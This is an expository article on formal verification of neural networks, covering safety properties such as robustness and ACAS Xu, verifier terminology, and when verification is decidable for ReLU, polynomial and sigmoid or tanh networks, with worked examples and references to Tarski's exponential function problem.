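# What it means for a neural network safety property to be verified or decidable

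## Safety properties of neural networks and the question put to a verifier

Neural network verification means proving mathematically, nearly always by computer, that a trained network behaves in a stated way on every input from a stated set. Engineers want such proofs for networks that steer aircraft, drive cars or help with medical diagnosis, where an error on a single input can matter. A property of a particular network is *verified* when a program has proved that the network has it. Verification is *decidable* for a whole family of networks and properties if some algorithm can determine in every case whether the network has the property.

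### Feedforward networks

A feedforward network is a function built in layers. The input layer holds the input values. Each unit in a later layer multiplies the previous layer's values by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the products and another fixed number called a bias, and applies an activation function to the total. The output layer usually has no activation function. Hidden layer i computes V_i = σ(W_i V_(i−1) + B_i), where V_i holds the layer's values, W_i its weights, and B_i its biases, and σ is the activation function.

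Verification starts after training has fixed the weights and biases. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, take these to be rational numbers, so a network can be written as finite text that an algorithm can read.

Without activation functions, the layers would combine into one linear formula, and verification would be easy. The most common activation function in this field is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU unit is "on" when its input is positive and "off" otherwise.

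Here is a network small enough to work out by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLU units. Both units receive z = x1 − x2, and one of them also has a bias of −0.5. The output is their difference:

N = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 0.5)

At the input (1, 0), z is 1, the units return 1 and 0.5, and N = 0.5. At (0.3, 0), z is 0.3. One unit returns 0.3, the other receives −0.2 and returns 0, and N = 0.3. In general, when z is zero or negative, both units are off and N = 0. When z is between 0 and 0.5, only one unit is on and N = z. When z is above 0.5, both are on and N = z − (z − 0.5) = 0.5. So the range of N is the interval from 0 to 0.5.

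### Safety properties

A safety property names a set X of allowed inputs and a set Y of allowed outputs, and states:

for all x in X, N(x) is in Y.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the definition in this form. In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) call the condition on the inputs a precondition and the condition on the outputs a postcondition, as in ordinary software verification.

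When X is the whole square of inputs, the safety property N ≤ 0.6 is true of the small network because N never exceeds 0.5. The safety property N ≤ 0.4 is false because the input (1, 0) gives 0.5. This input is a counterexample, meaning an allowed input on which the property fails.

The best-known safety property is robustness. Take a reference input x0, such as a photograph, and a distance ε. The allowed inputs form a ball of radius ε around x0, and the network must put all of them in the class where it puts x0:

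for all x with ‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε, class(N(x)) = class(N(x0)).

In an image classifier, the class is normally the output with the highest score. The bars stand for a chosen measure of distance, often the largest change to any single coordinate. Kwiatkowska and Zhang's version uses the *correct* label of x0 instead of the network's own answer. If the network gets x0 wrong, their version automatically fails, while the version above can still hold.

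Suppose the small network classifies inputs as "high" where N ≥ 0.25 and "low" everywhere else, and take (1, 0), a "high" input, as the reference. If each coordinate changes by at most ε, the lowest value z can reach is 1 − 2ε, so the class stays the same for every change up to ε = 0.375. At ε = 0.4, the allowed changes include the input (0.6, 0.4), where N = 0.2 and the class is "low". Kwiatkowska and Zhang call the largest ε that guarantees the same class, here 0.375, the maximal safe radius.

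Many safety properties don't involve images. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics hardware. They explored replacing the table with 45 small networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested their method on prototypes of these networks. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five inputs, which are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

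One of the ten properties Katz and colleagues wrote down covers an intruder straight ahead and closing. It applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, and on a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians (almost exactly opposite), with the drone flying at least 980 feet per second and the intruder at least 960. For these inputs, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Their program proved this property for all 42 networks they tried. The networks are still used as a benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 186 ACAS Xu queries among the annual contest's problems.

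A safety property, as defined here, may not match what is actually dangerous. Katz and colleagues also checked that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The property failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. A proof or a counterexample applies only to the sets of inputs and outputs that someone specified, and people who know about aircraft have to judge whether those sets capture danger.

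### Why passing tests is not enough

Certification work on ACAS Xu had included 1.5 million simulated encounters before anyone tried to verify its networks. Katz and colleagues call this insufficient because the inputs vary continuously and a fault can lie between the tested points. The small network gives a fair idea of how bad that can be.

Say a tester evaluates N at every point of the square whose coordinates are multiples of 0.1. That makes 121 tests, and the highest output is 0.5, comfortably under 0.6. Now add three ReLU units to the network:

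N′ = N + 20 × [ReLU(z − 0.54) − 2 ReLU(z − 0.55) + ReLU(z − 0.56)]

The bracket is zero unless z lies between 0.54 and 0.56, and z is a multiple of 0.1 at every test point, so N and N′ agree on all 121 tests. But at (0.55, 0) the bracket equals 0.01, the extra term adds 0.2, and N′ = 0.7. N therefore satisfies the property that the output is at most 0.6, while N′ violates it. The violating inputs fill less than half a percent of the square. If a tester adds more points, a thinner spike with larger weights will fit between them. The weights distinguish the two networks with certainty, and a verifier reasons from the weights.

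Testing works much better against N ≤ 0.4, which fails wherever z exceeds 0.4, or on 18 percent of the square. A few dozen random inputs would almost surely include a counterexample, and one is enough to disprove the property. Real counterexamples can be much harder to find. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark called SoundnessBench, which contains counterexamples deliberately planted where the usual search methods have trouble finding them. A verifier that reports "no violation" merely because its search found none will get some of those cases wrong.

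### The reversed question

A verification query consists of one network together with one property. The natural question to ask about it is whether every allowed input gives an allowed output. Verifiers work on the opposite question:

is there an x in X such that N(x) is *not* in Y?

Answering this question also answers the original, with "yes" and "no" swapped. The terms for the answers come from logic solvers and often confuse newcomers. The query is *satisfiable* (SAT) if such an x exists and *unsatisfiable* (UNSAT) if none does, so **"unsatisfiable" means that the property holds**. To check N ≤ 0.6, the verifier looks for an input with N > 0.6, and the correct answer is UNSAT. To check N ≤ 0.4, it looks for an input with N > 0.4, and the correct answer is SAT because (1, 0) is such an input.

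The reversal is visible in the files that people feed to verifiers. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define the current version of the field's common query language. Leaving out the line with the version number, the query for N ≤ 0.6 looks like this:

```
(declare-network N
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
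(assert (> Y[0] 0.6))
```

The last line states the negation of what the user hopes to prove. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that users of the older version of the language had to write this negation by hand, which is easy to get wrong. For instance, the negation of "≤" is ">", not "≥", and the difference matters when the output equals the bound. N ≤ 0.5 is true of the small network, yet a query asking for N ≥ 0.5 comes back satisfiable, because (1, 0) gives exactly 0.5. Agate, an early-stage tool in the 2026 competition, could not yet read strict inequalities when its author submitted it.

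Even specialists can mislabel a verifier's answer. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) explains that SAT means an adversarial example violates the safety property, but says in the same sentence that this outcome "is referred to as safe". Notation also varies between papers. *MUC-G4* (2025) uses Q for the outputs that the user wants, while *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the outputs that the user wants to rule out. A reader therefore has to check in each paper whether the set in the formula contains the wanted or the unwanted outputs.

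### Sound and complete

A verifier is *sound* if it never gives a wrong answer. It is *complete* if it halts with a definite answer on every query in its class. A class is a set of queries, usually infinite, such as all ReLU networks with linear properties. Isac and colleagues use both terms this way.

Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete. They compute outer bounds on the output, and when the bounds are too loose to prove a true property, they end in what *FAME* (2026) calls a "don't know" state. A complete verifier is not necessarily fast. The Reluplex algorithm is complete for ReLU networks, but it timed out on one of the ten ACAS Xu properties and, for another property, on 4 of the 45 networks.

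Authors use "complete" in several incompatible ways. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu et al., 2019), *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), and *Sciduction* (Seshia, 2012), which is about verification in general, each define it differently. Two simple programs show the differences. The Pessimist immediately answers "violated" to every query. The Searcher evaluates the network at one rational point after another, answers "violated" if it finds a counterexample, and otherwise keeps going. It soon stops on N ≤ 0.4 but runs forever on N ≤ 0.6. The table applies the definitions to both programs, for properties of the form N ≤ c of the small network.

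| Source | A verifier is complete if it | Pessimist | Searcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isac and colleagues | always halts | complete | not complete |
| Liu and colleagues | never returns "unknown", and is right whenever it returns "violated" | not complete | complete |
| *No Soundness in the Real World* | recognises every true property as true | not complete | not complete |
| Seshia | answers "no" whenever the property fails | complete | complete |

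Papers also define "sound" differently. Liu and colleagues, like Kwiatkowska and Zhang, apply soundness only to the answer "holds" and count a false alarm against completeness. The Pessimist never answers "holds", so it is sound by this definition, but it is unsound by Isac and colleagues' definition because it reports violations that do not exist. Katz and colleagues use "complete" in another sense, taken from logic. They call their system of rules complete because some sequence of steps always leads to an answer, and they argue separately that a particular way of choosing the steps always reaches one.

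Definitions of "sound and complete" differ on whether a verifier must halt. Under Isac and colleagues' definition, a sound and complete verifier is a decision procedure for its class, an algorithm that halts with the right answer on every query. Liu and colleagues' definition also includes the Searcher, which never returns an answer when the property is true. They treat termination as a separate requirement and state that every method in their survey meets it.

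## Whether "decidable" means that a procedure exists or that one is known

In computability theory, the study of which problems algorithms can solve, "decidable" means that a decision procedure exists, even if nobody has found it. People outside the field often use the word for the stronger claim that a method is available, so an engineer who hears that verification is decidable may expect a working tool when someone has only proved that a procedure exists.

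### The definition

A *decision problem* is a family of yes-or-no questions, each written as a finite string that a program can read. "Is this whole number prime?" is a decision problem with one question for each number. A class of verification queries is another, with one question for each pair of network and property. Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable Problems*, calls a family undecidable if no algorithm "terminates with the correct answer for every problem in the family". The family is decidable if some algorithm does. He uses "algorithm" to mean a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program with no limit on time or memory.

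This definition doesn't depend on what people know. Neither does the textbook definition quoted in a newsletter for programmers, *What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway*, which requires only that "there is" a Turing machine that always halts, accepts the strings with the property and rejects the others. One set of lecture notes states the point in a heading, *decidable doesn't mean we know how to solve it* (1998).

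A class is *semi-decidable* if some algorithm halts on exactly the queries whose answer is yes. One example is the class of queries that ask whether a ReLU network N on the unit square violates a property of the form N ≤ c. The Searcher, which tries the rational points one after another, stops only if it finds a counterexample. If some input gives an output above c, so do the inputs close to it, because N is continuous, and some of those inputs are rational. The Searcher therefore halts exactly when there is a violation.

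*Algorithms for recognizing knots and 3-manifolds* points out that one-sided algorithms like this are often easier to find than decision procedures. Finding one doesn't show that the class is decidable, but also finding a program that halts exactly when the property holds would, because a computer could alternate between the two until one stopped. Poonen describes a version of this for logic, which alternates between looking for a proof of a statement and looking for a proof of its negation. That search can go on forever, because there may be no proof of either.

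### A single question is always decidable

A decision procedure exists for the class containing only the query of whether the small network satisfies N ≤ 0.6. One program prints "yes" and stops, another prints "no" and stops, and one of the two is right. The argument doesn't depend on the network, so it works equally well for one with a trillion weights. Poonen concludes that nobody can sensibly call a single yes-or-no question undecidable in this sense, even if nobody knows which algorithm gives the right answer.

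Any finite set of queries is decidable, because a program can look up the answers in a table. The 2026 competition has 186 ACAS Xu queries, so there are 2^186 possible tables of yes-or-no answers, and one of them is correct. A program that uses the correct table is a decision procedure for the benchmark, even if nobody knows which table that is. The ACAS Xu benchmark is therefore decidable, but this fact doesn't identify the correct table, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether the aircraft will turn.

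The Riemann hypothesis is a good example because its answer came so recently. It states that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line, and it has strong consequences for how the prime numbers are spread out. Mathematicians had tried to prove it for more than 150 years. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, who had worked on it with the AI model Claude, released a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by members of the Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long.

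The one-question problem "is the Riemann hypothesis true?" was already decidable before the hypothesis was proved. The program that prints "yes" was correct even in the nineteenth century. In October 2026 most mathematicians would have bet on that program over the one that prints "no", but nobody could show that it was correct until the proof was found.

### Algorithms that exist without anyone having them

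The distinction also applies to problems with infinitely many inputs. *In Constructive and Informal Mathematics, in Contradistinction to Any Empirical Science* (2023) gives the example of deciding, for each whole number n, whether the decimal expansion of π contains n zeros in a row. If π contains arbitrarily long runs of zeros, the program that always answers "yes" is correct. Otherwise, the longest run has some length k, and the correct program answers "yes" for n up to k and "no" for larger n. Each of these programs is only a line or two long, and one of them must be correct. The problem is therefore decidable, but the paper reports no known algorithm that solves it.

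A similar argument works for a fixed neural network M on the unit square, even if M is a sigmoid network, a kind for which decidability in general is an open question. The class consists of one property, M ≤ c, for each rational number c. A program can calculate m, the highest output of M, to any desired accuracy by evaluating M on finer and finer grids, because the weights limit how much the output can change between grid points.

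- If m is irrational, it never equals c. The program calculates m more and more accurately until it is clear which of the two is larger, and then answers.
- If m is rational, that program would run forever when c = m. A different program, with the exact value of m written into it, just compares the two numbers.

Either way, there is a decision procedure for this network's thresholds, but the argument doesn't show which program it is. It also doesn't give a single procedure for all such networks, since each network has its own program.

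The best-known results of this kind come from graph theory, where a graph is a set of points with edges joining some of them. A *minor* of a graph is any graph made from it by deleting points and edges and by shrinking edges until their ends merge. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved, in a series of papers published between 1983 and 2004, that every property that passes from a graph to all of its minors has a finite list of forbidden minors. A graph has the property exactly when none of its minors is on the list.

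One such property is that a graph can be drawn on paper without crossing edges. Its list has two graphs: five points all joined to one another, and two groups of three points with every point joined to all three in the other group. For any fixed graph on a list, an algorithm can test in polynomial time whether a given graph contains it. (Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input.) Running this test for each graph on the list therefore decides whether the given graph has the property.

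The theorem guarantees that a finite list exists but doesn't supply it. For example, a graph is *knotless* if it can be placed in three-dimensional space so that none of its closed loops forms a knot. The graph of seven points all joined to one another is not knotless. A graph has infinitely many placements, so trying them one by one can never show that it isn't knotless. But every minor of a knotless graph is also knotless, so a finite list exists, and so does a polynomial-time decision procedure that uses it. Nobody can write that procedure down without the list. Fellows and Langston (1988), in *Nonconstructive tools for proving polynomial-time decidability*, used the theorem in this way on several problems whose difficulty was otherwise unknown. Such results have sometimes prompted researchers to look for an algorithm they could run, and they have found one by quite different means.

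We cannot always expect to find the missing algorithm eventually. Richman (2000), in *nonconstructive existence proofs of algorithms*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, gives a counterexample. For each n, there are finitely many C programs of length at most n, so there is a correct table showing which of them eventually halt. But no algorithm can take n and produce the table. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

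Richman's example also shows why the definition is only interesting for infinite classes. The set of verification queries that fit in a one-gigabyte file is finite, and therefore decidable, whatever kind of network or software the queries describe. Decidability for *all* ReLU networks is a much stronger claim because a single program of fixed length has to handle networks of every size.

### Undecidable classes and independent statements

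Logicians also call a single statement "undecidable" in an axiom system if neither the statement nor its negation follows from the axioms. This sense doesn't involve algorithms. The usual example is the continuum hypothesis, which states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. It can be neither proved nor disproved from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, if ZFC is consistent. Poonen notes that "independent" is an adequate word for this, and that modern authors mostly keep "undecidable" for families of questions.

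The problem whose only question is "Is the continuum hypothesis true?" is decidable, at least for anyone who accepts that the hypothesis is either true or false, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly. But the hypothesis is independent of ZFC, so no proof from ZFC can show which program is correct.

The two uses are still connected, in a way that matters for verification. If an axiom system gives no false answers to an undecidable class of questions, and a program can list its axioms, then the system must leave some question in the class unsettled. If it settled them all, a program could answer any question in the class by generating the system's theorems one after another until the answer appeared. That program would be a decision procedure, which an undecidable class doesn't have.

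The system must leave infinitely many questions unsettled. If it left only finitely many, a procedure could look up their answers in a table and answer the rest by searching through theorems. This step of Poonen's argument requires only that the table exists, so it depends on reading "decidable" to mean that a procedure exists.

Now suppose that the class consists of safety properties whose counterexamples can be confirmed by a finite calculation. Any property in this class that is independent of the axioms must be true, because if it were false, computing the network's output on a counterexample would prove it false. Poonen makes the same argument about equations. Assuming that ZFC is consistent and proves only true theorems about integers, one could in principle write down a polynomial equation that has no integer solutions, although ZFC does not prove this. Similarly, a safety property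 could be true of the network but unprovable in the logic that a verifier uses. A stronger set of axioms might still prove it.

### The case for requiring a known method

Many people will feel that a program nobody can identify doesn't solve anything. Constructive mathematics formalizes this objection by requiring a proof that something exists to outline a method of finding it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* explains. In constructive mathematics, a single statement P is decidable once someone has proved "P or not P", which requires a proof of P, a refutation of P, or a method that is sure to produce one of them.

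The two one-word programs fail this test. *Lectures on Constructive Set Theory* (1998) has nearly the same example. Let b be 0 if some statement A is true, and 1 otherwise. In ordinary mathematics b is a well-defined number, but under the constructive rule nobody has constructed it until someone proves or refutes A.

There is a good practical case for taking "decidable" to mean that a procedure is known. A constructive proof that a class is decidable contains the decision procedure, so whoever has the proof can write the program. Hermann Weyl complained that pure existence proofs "inform the world that a treasure exists without disclosing its location", and an engineer choosing a verifier needs the procedure itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* adds that mathematics which uses "or" and "there exists" in the ordinary, wider sense generally can't be interpreted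 as computation. Engineers who call a problem decidable often have a usable method in mind.

The early theory was also closer to this view than its modern definitions suggest. Church's *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory* (1936) describes a class of problems in which the task is "to find" a function that one can effectively calculate. His opening example is to determine, for any given n, whether xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has a solution in positive integers. By Fermat's last theorem, a correct program answers "yes" for 1 and 2 and "no" for everything else. That program existed in 1936, but nobody could show that it was correct until the theorem was proved in the 1990s, so in Church's terms the function had not yet been found. Church also considered whether a proof that a calculation will finish has to be constructive, and in a footnote he left the criterion "to the reader".

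A drawback of requiring a known method is that whether a statement is decidable can change over time. L. E. J. Brouwer, who founded the constructive school called intuitionism, accepted this. Raatikainen (2004), in *Conceptions of truth in intuitionism*, finds four kinds of mathematical statement in Brouwer's papers of the 1950s: those with a proof, those with a refutation, open ones for which we know an algorithm that would decide them, and open ones for which we know none. Brouwer's example of the last kind was Fermat's last theorem, and he allowed that such a statement could change its status if somebody found a method.

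If "decidable" meant that a procedure is known, the Riemann hypothesis would have become decidable in November 2026. A strict constructivist might not accept even that, because the Lean proof uses an axiom of choice that brings in the classical rule "P or not P" for every statement. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists this axiom, after an audit, as one of the three behind the proof. On the same definition, if only one researcher knew the decision procedure for a class of networks, the class would be decidable only for that researcher.

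The bigger problem with using "decidable" to mean that a procedure is currently known is that people could no longer use the word to ask whether one is possible. The answer to whether a class of networks is decidable would be "no" until somebody published a procedure, and anybody could find that answer by checking the literature. Raatikainen makes a parallel point about truth. If Bob wonders whether a hypothesis is true, he isn't wondering whether today's methods can prove it, and if only later methods can, his conjecture was not wrong in the meantime. "Undecidable" would also become a far weaker claim, because it would mean only that nobody has an algorithm yet, while Turing's theorem rules out every algorithm for the halting problem, including any that people might think of in a thousand years.

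Constructivists can reply that truth does not depend on when a proof is found. Raatikainen reports that most contemporary intuitionists define truth by the possibility of a proof. He then asks what kind of possibility they mean. Physical possibility is too narrow, because some proofs would be too long for anyone to write. Logical possibility is too wide, because logic alone rarely excludes a proof of a statement or a proof of its negation. Mathematical possibility seems to presuppose the idea of mathematical truth that it was meant to explain. Intuitionists may be able to answer him, but people who work on verification don't need to settle this. They can use "decidable" to mean that a procedure exists and say separately whether anyone knows one.

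### Six claims about a network and its property

Much of the confusion about verification comes from running together claims that need quite different evidence. Here are six of them.

| Claim | Example |
|---|---|
| The property holds. | The small network's output never exceeds 0.5, so N ≤ 0.6 was true before anyone worked it out. |
| The property has a proof in a stated system. | The Riemann hypothesis has a proof from Lean's three standard axioms. |
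| A decision procedure exists for the class. | One exists for knotless graphs, by the Robertson–Seymour theorem. |
| Someone knows a decision procedure. | Reluplex is one for ReLU networks with linear properties. |
| A procedure ran on this network and finished. | Reluplex proved the ACAS Xu property about an intruder straight ahead for all 42 networks in that test. |
| Someone checked the answer. | Several independently written programs checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. |

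Calling a network verified requires a proof about that network or a finished run of a correct procedure on it. The run counts because its steps amount to a proof, but relying on it means trusting that the procedure is correct and that the program implements it correctly.

Showing that a class of properties is decidable does not verify any property in it. The queries N ≤ 0.6 and N′ ≤ 0.6, about the small network and its spiked version, belong to the same decidable class, yet one property is true and the other is false. Knowing a decision procedure isn't enough either. Reluplex is a decision procedure for all the ACAS Xu queries it was tested on, but it timed out on some of them and gave no answer for those.

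A proof about one network is enough to verify that network, even if the property is undecidable for the class it belongs to. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can tell, for every computer program, whether its outputs ever exceed a given limit. But if a program's last step replaces every output above 0.6 with 0.6, that step alone proves that the program never returns more than 0.6, whatever neural network or other code comes before it. Undecidability rules out a single method that works for all programs, but engineers can still prove properties of many particular programs, especially ones they design to make the proof easy.

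What does it take to have an answer checked? The Riemann proof is a demanding model because hardly anyone could have checked it by reading. The Lean and Mathlib communities worked through four requirements:

1. *The statement is the right one.* Experts in Lean and in number theory had already vetted the version of the hypothesis in Lean's library.
2. *The code compiles.* Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof file.
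3. *The code proves that statement.* Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's files with the library's version and found them identical.
4. *The proof is valid.* Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

Sutherland reports that the source consisted of 175,187 modules and that one of the independent checkers got through the whole exported proof in under 28 minutes. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. The checkers ran on an inert copy of the proof so that any malicious code hidden in the source files could not interfere.

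A similar list for a neural network would start with the query file. Does it contain the intended network and the intended property, with the negation the right way round? Did the verifier finish without an error, and does its answer belong to that file? Did the verifier also produce a certificate, which is data that a separate, simpler program can use to check the answer, and did that program accept it? An answer of "unsatisfiable" alone does not settle the last question.

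### A known procedure that nobody can run

For many image classifiers, we know an obvious decision procedure. Suppose a classifier reads 28-by-28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, where each pixel is an integer from 0 to 255. The procedure evaluates the network on every allowed image and answers "violated" if any of them gets a forbidden output, or "holds" if none does.

This procedure always halts with the right answer, so it is sound and complete for every network of this kind, whatever the activation function, as long as "the network" means the program as it runs, including the computer's rounding. But there are too many images to test. Each has 784 pixels of 8 bits, or 6,272 bits, which makes 2^6272 possible images, or about 10^1888. A computer that tested a billion billion images every second would need more than 10^1862 years.

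Exhaustive search is still impractical when restricted to small changes. Suppose each pixel of one reference image can stay the same or get one level lighter or darker, which a person would hardly notice. If no pixel is already fully black or fully white, there are 3^784 images to check, or about 10^374. This doesn't affect decidability, which doesn't depend on how long an algorithm takes. *Algorithms for recognizing knots and 3-manifolds* calls running time a "rather different issue".

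Trying every input works well when there are few enough of them. If x1 and x2 are 8-bit numbers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the small network has only 65,536 possible inputs, and a laptop can try them all in moments. N's output is at most 0.6 on every one, which verifies the property for those inputs only. N′ fails the same test because its output is about 0.68 at x1 = 140/255 and x2 = 0. If x1 and x2 can be any real numbers between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many inputs, and trying them all would never end.

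## Networks evaluated once: decidable for ReLU, open for sigmoid and tanh

A feedforward network runs once per input. If the inputs can be any real numbers in the allowed set and the arithmetic is exact, unlike the rounded arithmetic of a real computer, what people know about decidability depends mostly on the activation function. For ReLU networks, there is a short decision procedure. The *sigmoid* and the *hyperbolic tangent* (tanh) are smooth, S-shaped activation functions, and nobody knows whether verification is decidable for networks that use them in two or more hidden layers.

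### One linear program for each activation pattern

An activation pattern records which ReLU units are on and which are off. For a fixed pattern, every "on" unit passes its input through unchanged and every "off" unit returns zero, so the whole network reduces to one linear formula in its input x. An input x produces the pattern if the input to each "on" unit is at least 0 and the input to each "off" unit is at most 0. These conditions are linear in x even in a deep network, because fixing the first layer's pattern makes its outputs linear in x, which makes the second layer's inputs linear, and so on.

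Looking for a counterexample with a given pattern therefore means looking for a solution to a list of linear inequalities. This is linear programming, which standard algorithms solve exactly when the numbers are rational. The whole procedure has three steps:

1. List the 2^n patterns of the network's n ReLU units.
2. For each pattern, write down the inequalities for the allowed inputs, the pattern and the violation of the property, and solve them.
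3. If any of these linear programs has a solution, answer SAT and return the solution as a counterexample. Otherwise, answer UNSAT.

The small network has two ReLU units, which receive z and z − 0.5, so it has four patterns.

| Unit receiving z | Unit receiving z − 0.5 | Inputs with this pattern | Formula for N | Highest N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | z ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 ≤ z ≤ 0.5 | z | 0.5 |
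| on | on | z ≥ 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| off | on | none | | |

The last pattern is impossible because z would have to be at most 0 and at least 0.5. In the other three, N never exceeds 0.5, so the query N > 0.6 is unsatisfiable and the property N ≤ 0.6 holds. The property N ≤ 0.4 fails, with a counterexample at (0.5, 0) from the second row. The procedure also correctly verifies N ≤ 0.5, even though the highest output equals the threshold, because linear programming finds the maximum as an exact fraction.

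If a property can fail in several ways, each pattern needs a linear program for each way. For example, a classifier with ten classes is not robust if any of the nine other classes scores higher than the original one, so each pattern needs nine linear programs. The same method works for other piecewise linear activation functions, but with a longer list of patterns.

Each additional unit doubles the number of patterns. An ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLU units has 2^300 patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. Practical verifiers rule out most of them in bulk. Because the problem is NP-complete, no method is expected to be fast on every query. The problem is still decidable because there are finitely many patterns and each linear program finishes.

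### Polynomial activations

The logician Alfred Tarski found a much more general procedure, which he published in 1951. It decides every statement about the real numbers that combines addition, multiplication, comparisons, "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". It works by *quantifier elimination*, which replaces a statement that some number exists with an equivalent condition on the numbers that remain. For instance, "there is a real w with aw² + bw + c = 0" is true exactly when one of these conditions holds:

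- a ≠ 0 and b² − 4ac ≥ 0
- a = 0 and b ≠ 0
- a, b and c are all 0.

None of the conditions contains w. Tarski showed how to remove every quantified variable in this way, until only comparisons between fixed numbers are left.

A query about a network whose activation function is a polynomial, such as t², is a statement of this kind: there are inputs in X whose output, a polynomial in the inputs, lies outside Y. Tarski's procedure therefore decides it. ReLU is covered as well, because a formula can treat the cases t > 0 and t ≤ 0 separately. (The formula that Isac and colleagues print for ReLU accidentally leaves no possible output when the input is exactly 0, but this is easy to repair.)

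Verification can be decidable even when the activation function is S-shaped. The softsign function, t/(1 + |t|), rises smoothly from −1 to 1, much as tanh does. Its output y is defined by the equation y(1 + |t|) = t, which uses only addition, multiplication and the sign of t, so verification of softsign networks is decidable.

### Tarski's exponential function problem

The sigmoid and tanh involve the exponential function:

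σ(t) = e^t / (e^t + 1)

tanh(t) = (e^t − e^(−t)) / (e^t + e^(−t))

No formula of Tarski's kind can define e^t for all real t. Tarski asked in the same paper whether a decision procedure would still exist if statements could also use the exponential function (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026, *On the Elementary Theory of the Real Exponential Field*). This question, known as *Tarski's exponential function problem*, is still open.

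Tarski's method doesn't carry over, because a counterexample due to Osgood shows that some quantifiers cannot be eliminated once e^x is allowed. In 1996, Alex Wilkie proved the weaker result that every statement in the language with e^x is equivalent to one that begins with "there exist numbers such that" and has no other quantifiers.

Adding a function to real arithmetic can make it undecidable. Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues give the argument for sine in *Algorithmic Applications of Schanuel's Conjecture*. A number x is an integer exactly when sin(xw) = 0 for every w with sin(w) = 0. Real arithmetic with sine can therefore express whether a polynomial equation has an integer solution, which no algorithm can decide for every equation. This doesn't show that verification is undecidable for networks with sine activations, because a layer multiplies only by fixed weights, while the argument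 multiplies two unknowns, x and w.

The exponential function has no zeros to mark out the whole numbers in this way. Wilkie's work also implies that any set of real numbers definable with the exponential function consists of finitely many intervals and points, so the whole numbers can't be defined with it.

### Translating between networks and exponential arithmetic

If Tarski's exponential problem has a positive answer, verification is decidable for sigmoid and tanh networks. The proof rewrites the query. Take a smooth counterpart of the small network, with the same inputs and with sigmoids in place of the ReLUs:

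S = σ(z) − σ(z − 0.5)

To ask whether S can exceed 0.125, introduce a variable for the output of each unit and look for numbers such that

- x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, and z = x1 − x2
- (e^z + 1) · y1 = e^z
- (e^(z−0.5) + 1) · y2 = e^(z−0.5)
- y1 − y2 > 0.125.

The second and third lines force y1 = σ(z) and y2 = σ(z − 0.5). The same translation works for tanh and any number of layers, so a decision procedure for exponential arithmetic would decide every such query. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) used this translation for sigmoid networks.

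Isac and colleagues also proved a result in the opposite direction, about whether a sound and complete verifier for networks with smooth activations could decide every statement of exponential arithmetic. The obstacle is that exponential arithmetic multiplies values by each other, while a layer can multiply a value only by a fixed weight. Logarithms solve this for positive numbers because ln(ab) = ln(a) + ln(b), and separate cases cover zero and negative numbers. The remaining step is to obtain ln from the activation functions.

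For this, Isac and colleagues use a third activation function, NLReLU, defined as ln(ReLU(t) + 1). If x is at least 1, then ln(x) is just NLReLU(x − 1). For x between 0 and 1, they combine three functions:

- σ⁻¹(x) = ln(x) − ln(1 − x)
- 2 tanh⁻¹(x) = ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x)
- NLReLU(x) = ln(1 + x).

Subtracting the second from the first and adding the third cancels everything except ln(x). At x = 0.5, for example, this gives 0 − 1.0986 + 0.4055 = −0.6931, which is ln(0.5). The inverse functions don't have to be added separately, because a query can include a variable a with the constraint σ(a) = x.

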